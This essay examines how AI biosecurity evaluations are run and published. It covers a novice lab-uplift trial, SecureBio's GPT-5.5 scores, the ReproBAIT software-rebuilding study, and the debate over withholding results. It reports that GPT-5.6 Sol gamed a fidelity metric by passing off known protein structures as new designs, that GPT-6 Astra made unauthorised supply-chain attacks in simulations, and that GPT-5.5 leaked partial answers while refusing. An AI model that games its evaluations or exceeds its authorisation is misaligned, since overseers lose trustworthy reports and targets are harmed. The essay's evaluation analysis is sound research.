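The trial ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. All of them took a four-hour course on using language models. The team then randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

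Participants worked alone and had to find out for themselves how to do five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, joining DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the team chose safe, unrelated materials for each one. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

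These numbers are too small to show whether the models helped. The ratio between the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the tasks proved much harder. At the rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

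Other results tended to favour the model group. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

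To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the probability of any benefit at about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

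The interval includes both a moderate loss and a gain of more than two and a half times, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a meaningful effect, though it makes a very large one unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the result in much the same way, with some confidence that there was no large effect and signs of a modest one.

In the trial, participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers could check this. That looks different from the UK institute's internal studies, but the trial's estimate was very imprecise and was in the same direction as the institute's finding, so the two do not really conflict.

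The trial's date and setting also limit what it shows. The models were newer than Sonnet 3.5 and o1, so the trial is indirect evidence that those two would not have given novices a very large advantage on these tasks either, but it is a poor guide to later models. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the work on DNA and never asked anyone to run the whole process. On the other hand, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and more skilled users might have got more help.

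### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Novices have gained far more in tests on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On SecureBio's virology questions, novices with models scored 28 per cent and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

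One explanation for the gap between results on screen and results in the lab is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. However, Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

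*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined that second explanation using the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on a planning step in the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work. The notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

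By that count, up to 41 per cent of those with a workable plan succeeded at the practical part, compared with 21 per cent in the original count. The rate for novices in general may be lower, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even with a correct plan. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions, so they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

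## 2025 and 2026: who publishes biology results for named models

Judging by the titles and summaries in AISI's list of posts, the UK institute published no biology scores for a named language model in the 22 months after the report on o1. The gap ended on 26 October 2026 with a study of whether AI models can rebuild specialised software for biology, which is very different from testing what a model knows about pathogens. The US institute kept testing models, but in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology questions, published detailed biology results for one unreleased model in 2026.

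### Named models in cyber security

The UK institute regularly names the models it has tested for hacking. Even the one-line summaries in AISI's list of its 2026 posts contain specific findings:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models on simulated attacks with many steps.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.
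- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.
- GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

The finding on GPT-5.5 links a named model to a complete task. A similar finding for biology would identify the first model to write a feasible laboratory protocol. The institute's *Trends Report* does not name that model.

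In November 2025 the institute also published findings on whether three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, behaved as their developer intended. This fits the evidence from the petunia test that the institute probably withholds biology results because of what the tests contain.

### Rebuilding software for biology

The institute published two posts on biology on 26 October 2026. One, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), examines leaving risky material out of the training data as a safeguard for protein models that anyone can download. The institute found that the safeguard works, but that further training may undo it.

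The other post introduces a test that the institute built with SecureBio. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four named models to rebuild AI tools that biologists use to design molecules and proteins. Some developers keep the code for such tools private, either to sell access or to limit misuse, but this gives little protection if a model can reconstruct the tool from a published description.

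Each model received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. It had no internet access. The researchers then compared the rebuilt tool with the original on a single measure:

reproduction fidelity = (score of rebuilt tool / score of original tool) × 100

If the original scores 0.50 and the copy 0.45, the fidelity is 90 per cent. These are the averages over three attempts with the full paper:

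| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed tool for designing molecules | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | 22.8% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 18.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.6 per cent on RFdiffusion3, far ahead of the other three models. The score was misleading because the model had built a program that looked up known protein structures and returned them as if they were new. Between 86 and 98 per cent of its structures were nearly identical to entries in a public database.

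A fidelity above 100 per cent means the model tuned its tool to the chosen measure, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not claim that the copy is better overall. The models may also have remembered ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022. Another language model checked the records of their work and found possible signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts. The low scores on RFdiffusion3 may be partly due to the 12-hour limit, since the tool's own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for that long.

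The study reports the score for every attempt and explains how some of the scores could mislead. But it mainly measures programming and machine learning, and it has no human baseline. It doesn't show whether any of the four models could guide a person through laboratory work. All four were already available, so the results could not have informed a decision to release them.

Most of the material for the test came from published papers, which may have made the results easier to release. The researchers withheld the name of the molecule-design tool because of "commercial sensitivity", and left out its publication date because the date could identify the tool. In the *Trends Report*, by contrast, the institute had withheld details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse.

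### The US institute's halt on publication

On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the US institute test new models before release. Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not immediately explain why.

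In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* gave a fuller account. People familiar with the matter said White House officials had ordered the institute to remove the announcement. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had also told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The institute continued to test models internally.

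The order applied to all of the institute's model assessments, so the lack of new US biology results after June is not evidence of a decision specific to biology or of anything the tests found.

At least one of the institute's findings still became public in July, when the UK institute published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

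Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, still described the institute as no longer publishing its research. Critics feared that the government might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. By then OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

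The institute still publishes guidance on methods, such as the draft on uplift studies that NIST opened for comment in November. It has also helped a private company, Scale AI, develop a test and publish results. In late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on the test, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about two-thirds correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

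The government chose chemistry as the first subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in other fields. If Scale built one for biology, the public might see scores from a test the government helped design, even if the institute published no assessment of its own.

The rules for future American testing are also hard to examine. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for information about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined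 to hand over key documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework covers publishing biology results, or who would decide what to release.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

The UK institute published its findings on GPT-5.5's hacking skills, but its list of posts includes no biology results for that model. SecureBio published some biology results for it, after having access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026. The filter that normally blocks biological content was off, though the model could still refuse requests.

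SecureBio gave the newer version four sets of questions:

| Test | What it covers | Score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on selected pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that few experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

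GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the tests, except one who had answered only two of the World Class Bio questions. Experts often answered only part of a test, and SecureBio reports the model's rank among them but does not give their scores in the text. On the virology test, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice the average TIME had reported for virologists.

SecureBio gives margins of error between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. It ran each test at least ten times, so these margins probably measure how much the score varied from run to run. They are too small to include the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, which matters for judging how the model would do on similar ones. The standard error from that uncertainty could be as large as 2.8 points for the 322 virology questions (0.5 / √322) and 5.1 points for the 96 questions in World Class Bio.

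Refusals make it difficult to compare models. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test when SecureBio counted only the questions each model answered, but Opus 4 had refused more than 90 per cent of the test's questions. A model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right scores 70 per cent on answered questions, but gives a user only seven correct answers. The ten it answered may also be easier than the rest.

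The agent tests were less conclusive. On ABC-Bench, a set of three tasks that combine biology and software, GPT-5.5 beat the median expert but did not get the top score among models on any task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the experts as biologists with PhDs, at least a year's experience of molecular biology and two years of coding. On a second set of tasks, which involved using specialised AI tools for protein design, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability.

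In some of those refusals, the model declined the request but then provided part of the answer, so a simple count of refusals would make its safeguards look stronger than they were.

SecureBio also described its expert probing, which neither joint report did for biology. Three specialists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions. The model usually gave general direction but withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably make the model less useful to novices, but that experienced people might still benefit.

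The model's scientific reasoning impressed the specialists. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a study that had not yet been published. But it sometimes misread papers, and it stuck to its false conclusions until someone pointed out the error.

SecureBio presents these findings without printing dangerous answers. Where it quotes one of the model's refusals, it replaces the harmful aim and the correct answers with general descriptions in square brackets. Readers can still see that the model gave away part of the answer while refusing.

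SecureBio did not systematically test whether jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", but it did not set a score at which a model would become too dangerous to release. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), by a data scientist at the University of Virginia, introduces a preprint that is mainly about the gap between such scores and real-world risk.

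Like the two institutes, SecureBio needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Its post does not state the terms of its access, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI reviewed the text or asked for changes. But the post contains far more than OpenAI's system card for o1, which has a single sentence on government tests.

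## The case for withholding biology results and the case for publishing them

SecureBio reported how a named model scored on private biology questions. The UK institute published no such score for either model in the joint reports, and neither institute has explained the decision. The UK institute has given general reasons for keeping some results and methods private. In February 2024 it cited manipulation of its tests, companies' proprietary information and national security, and in December 2025 it cited misuse. It may also have worried that early results would mislead people, but this is only an inference. It called its evaluations "preliminary in nature" in 2024 but did not give this as a reason for withholding them.

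### What an institute could disclose

An institute can publish some parts of a biology result and withhold others, and the parts differ a lot in how much they could help an attacker.

- **Questions.** Questions about harmless laboratory work give an attacker nothing new. Questions built around a real threat could show which steps experts consider hardest.
- **Correct answers.** In a test of hazardous knowledge these are the most dangerous part, because experts have checked them. Outside critics need them mainly to look for marking errors.
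- **The score.** A total of 61 per cent does not tell anyone how to do anything. At most, a high score might persuade someone that a model is worth trying.
- **The model's name.** A name could help an attacker choose a model, particularly one with weak safeguards. Without it, outsiders cannot rerun a public test or check what the developer has claimed.
- **Strengths and weaknesses.** Novices often cannot tell good advice from bad, so a detailed list of the subjects on which a model is reliable could help an attacker. Critics also learn more about risk from such a list than from a total.

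*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives examples of what could be too dangerous to publish: detailed information on acquiring weapons, on completing critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known. This information would appear in a test's questions and answers, so publishing only a percentage score would not reveal it.

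Combinations matter too. A named model's total across hundreds of questions reveals little. Its score on one specific dangerous step would reveal much more.

### Information hazards

Nobody can take back a published result, and the possible harm from a biological attack is very large. Even a small chance of helping an attacker might therefore outweigh the benefits of openness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, takes this precautionary view in its March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so creates no hazard. It also worries about attention hazards, meaning that a report could do harm just by making people aware that AI might help with an attack.

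Researchers have published alarming results despite this. Zhang, whose study found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks, acknowledges that the finding is an attention hazard. The paper gives combined results and leaves out anything that works as instructions. Zhang argues that biosecurity specialists need early evidence to design safeguards before such abilities become common.

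Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but they doubt that information hazards explain all of it, because developers also leave out harmless details. Their example is an uplift trial in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Participants with only internet access scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. Five times 25 per cent is 125 per cent, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores, and it is hard to see how giving it would have helped an attacker.

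The UK institute has a stronger case for withholding results than a company using ordinary question sets. It was developing tests with government experts that measured something closer to the feared harm than a public benchmark does, so its detailed scores could be more useful to an attacker. That is a strong reason to withhold questions and answers, a fair reason to withhold scores on narrow topics, and a weak reason to withhold an overall score or the number of questions.

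### Manipulation of the tests

The UK AI Safety Institute spent thousands of hours building its tests, which would lose much of their value if developers could train models on the questions. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network that includes both institutes, advises that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk.

Canada's AI safety institute says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (published by the country's industry department, ISED, in 2026) that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators may therefore have to hold back a large part of a question set to protect it.

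This argument applies to the questions but hardly to the scores. A developer that learns only that its model scored 61 per cent on 280 questions cannot tell which 171 the model got right. SecureBio publishes summary figures for this reason.

A developer could still use very detailed scores to learn which changes in training had helped. For example, if an institute reported results for groups of five questions, the developer could compare them across several versions of a model. Reporting only one or two broad figures for each model would avoid that problem.

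The UK institute itself cited manipulation only as a reason to keep its methods confidential, not its results.

### Company confidentiality

Companies give the government access voluntarily, so a company that objects to a published finding could refuse to let the government test its next model before release. On this view, a private warning that leads a company to improve its safeguards does more good than a public one that leads it to withdraw access.

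But the institutes published hacking scores from the same period of access, so this reason explains the missing biology results only if the developers set special terms for biology.

SecureBio writes in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* that developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also discloses whether it received funding, and publishes its own report alongside the company's so that nobody can quote its findings out of context.

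SecureBio has not obviously lost access to models by being open about its findings. After its critical report on GPT-5.5, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. That example involves only one developer and one evaluator, and a company might react differently to a government body whose findings could lead to new laws. Still, an institute could at least publish the terms of its access. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which would help readers judge whether the company had influenced the report.

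### Classified knowledge

UK AISI considers being able to use national security information one of the main advantages of testing by a state body. But the design of a test based on such information can reveal secrets. For example, if intelligence analysts know which obstacle has defeated past attackers, a set of questions about that obstacle reveals what they know, and even the title of a category might.

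But outsiders have to take this argument on trust, and secrecy can also hide the flaws of a badly designed test. An obvious solution is to run a separate unclassified test and publish it, and the US institute's use of LAB-Bench had much the same effect.

However, an unclassified test can give the wrong impression. If a model does badly on public questions about laboratory work but very well on a secret test of something more dangerous, publishing only the low score would be worse than publishing nothing.

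SecureBio handles a similar problem by stating whether the material it removed would significantly affect its conclusions. An institute could do the same without describing the secret test. This statement would be easy to write when the secret results agreed with the public ones. If they were worse, the statement itself would be sensitive, but the public would also have the most reason to want it.

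### Early results that mislead

Testers have little time before a release, and the version they receive may have faults, as the test version of o1 did. People may keep citing a low score as proof of safety long after better tests have replaced the one that produced it, and a high score can cause needless alarm.

Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to a model's knowledge. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that block risky biology tasks. The newer models are still improving on the tasks they do answer, so someone who compared only total scores would wrongly conclude that the models were getting worse.

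The usual remedy is to publish the uncertainty with the score. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scored 87 would not be measurably better. The institutes published their early hacking results with warnings of this kind, and the US institute did the same with its biology results.

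People do repeat numbers without the warnings that came with them, but of the five reasons, this is the least convincing as grounds for publishing nothing at all. People also draw conclusions when no results are published, and then they have no figures to correct those conclusions.

### What publication can achieve

The most direct benefit of publishing is a check on developers' claims. Ho and Berg point out that AI companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. These cases show why self-reporting is risky, though they are not evidence that AI developers have done anything similar.

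The industry accepts part of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes in a report on third-party assessments that outside assessors may help confirm safety claims. Testing that only the company and the government can see may well improve a model's safeguards, but it gives no one else a reason for confidence.

Legislators need to know how companies compare, but developers' own reports are a poor guide because each company chooses its own tests. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no public information on whether four of the eight AI companies they looked at (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for biological risk. A government institute can put the same private questions to every company's models. The UK institute already does much of this work, but its results omit names, so they cannot show whether one company is lagging behind on safety.

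McCaslin and colleagues add that early publication gives others time to prepare defences. They consider this especially important for models that anyone can download, because a developer often cannot reverse such a release.

Published details also let outsiders find mistakes. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti describe a case involving SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59 per cent on a version in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct option, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44 per cent, an improvement that the easier version had hidden. Outsiders could work this out because OpenAI had named the models and the test and described the answer format.

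Their other example is Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and his co-authors added human scores, the model was ahead of experts on three tests and possibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Readers of Google's report could see steady progress, but not that the model had reached expert level.

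The last benefit of publishing is avoiding false reassurance. If a government publishes only its least sensitive tests, people may think a model is safer than it is. For example, Sonnet's low ProtocolQA score could have reassured people before its virology result came out.

### Who wants more disclosure, and of what

None of these writers wants to publish dangerous questions and answers. The Frontier Model Forum and McCaslin and colleagues agree that evaluators should normally publish several things, including the model's accuracy, the human score and an example question with hazardous details removed. OpenAI had published such an example in 2024, but Reed and his co-authors found none in the three developers' reports they examined from spring 2025.

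The disagreement is mostly about whether to publish the context needed to interpret results. The Frontier Model Forum would share detailed interpretation only within trusted networks of experts, companies and government agencies. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to publish the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and to say whether they chose those scores before running the test. They have the better argument on this point, because readers cannot interpret a result without such a threshold and it is hard to see how an attacker would use one.

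They also differ over the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model. McCaslin and colleagues want these described in detail, or checked by an independent body if they are too sensitive to publish. The Forum would keep them within trusted networks because an attacker could copy them, though it admits that many experts disagree. The Forum's caution seems more reasonable here, since good tools and instructions can make any user's copy of the model more capable.

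The Forum's members are AI companies, which may have commercial reasons to disclose less. Yet even in its cautious brief, the Forum recommends much more disclosure than the UK institute provided in the joint reports. It says evaluators should normally publish their general method, main findings and limitations, with exceptions when the results are dangerous.

Governments have been slower to settle the matter. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported in February that the international network had agreed on transparency as a principle but still had to discuss what information evaluators should share. The Canadian institute proposed making maximum transparency the default. It would withhold biological datasets that contain dangerous material, but still explain how the evaluators had built and checked them. The UK's AISI promoted this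 piece on its website, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), as "a case for maximum transparency".

### The price of a public benchmark

The US institute avoided most disclosure problems by using LAB-Bench. The questions were already public and harmless, so publishing scores added almost no risk, and outsiders could repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing results from public benchmarks in full.

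The price was a test further from the feared harm, and one that models could memorise. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and has accuracy *a* on questions it has never seen, then:

public score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

A model that has memorised 20 per cent of the questions and can answer half of the others will score 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.60, or 60 per cent. A tester who also has unpublished questions of the same difficulty can estimate how much the model has memorised:

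*m* = (public score − private score) / (1 − private score) = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

About a fifth of LAB-Bench is not in the public version, so its creators could make this comparison, but the sample would be small. If the split was the same in every category, only about 27 ProtocolQA questions remain unpublished, and a 50 per cent score on those would have a standard error of nearly 10 points. A gap as large as the one in the example could easily be due to chance.

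Public tests also become less useful over time. By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that models had largely saturated LAB-Bench, meaning that scores were too high to show much difference between models.

NIST, the US institute's parent agency, announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Genomics is one of its first three subjects. The programme is meant to help developers understand how well their models perform, but the same approach could work for dual-use biology. It would prevent models from memorising the test data, though outsiders could no longer repeat the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that a private test stays useful only as long as its owner is willing to maintain it.

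### The forms of disclosure so far

| Form | Who used it | What readers learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed models, private questions | UK institute, May 2024 | How several models compared with experts | Who made each model, and how good the questions were |
| Named models, public questions | US institute, November and December 2024 | How each model compared with experts and other models, on a test anyone can repeat | Performance on more sensitive tasks |
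| No published findings | UK institute, November and December 2024 | That findings exist | The methods, scores and conclusions |
| Pooled trend, mostly private questions | UK institute, December 2025 | How fast models improved, and roughly when they passed experts | Which models did so, and what any one release added |
| Named model, mostly private questions | SecureBio, 2026 | How one model compared with experts, and where it was strong or weak | Most of the questions |

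The UK institute's trend report is probably the most useful of these for a minister planning a biosecurity budget, but it is much less useful for judging a particular release, which was the purpose of pre-deployment testing.

SecureBio's approach gives outsiders the most useful information with the least apparent danger, but readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement of the questions' quality. The UK institute used a similar approach once, for its petunia test.

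### Options in between

An institute could delay publishing its results. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators might disclose weaknesses an attacker could exploit once the developer has fixed them or after a set time, such as 12 months. Delay works less well for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot fix their copies. Delayed results also come too late to influence the model's release.

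For the two models in the joint reports, though, the case for publishing the UK biology findings after a delay is strong. By December 2026 those findings were about two years old, and an attacker had access to far more capable models. The institute may still be using the test questions, but it could publish the overall scores without revealing them.

An institute could also show its full results to vetted readers. Sharma, Singh and Choudhari (2026) propose something similar for high-risk methods in biology research, with controlled access to the methods and public summaries. Vetted readers can find errors that the institute's staff missed. But they may be unable to tell the public what they found, and the institute may choose readers who are unlikely to criticize it.

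McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard under which a developer that withholds sensitive details shows them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publishes that body's confirmation in its report. They do not say who should check an institute's own withheld results. In a joint exercise, the partner institute could do it. The US institute, for example, could have stated that it had read the UK biology findings and said whether they were similar to its own. Two allied governments are not fully independent of each other, but readers would have learned much more from such a statement than they did from the joint reports.

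The simplest option is to state a level of concern, such as low, medium or high. The Forum suggests that evaluators might publish little more than an overall risk level when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A level gives attackers no practical help, and anyone can understand it. However, it means little unless the institute has said in advance what results would lead to each level.

An institute also has to decide when to issue the statement. The Forum would let the results affect how much evaluators disclose, but then outsiders can learn about the results from what an institute withholds. Suppose an institute tests 100 models and 20 give worrying results. It withholds all 20, along with 8 of the other 80 for unrelated reasons. If the institute says nothing about a model, outsiders can infer a 71 per cent chance (20 / 28) that its results were worrying. An institute can avoid this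 by publishing a level for every model it tests.
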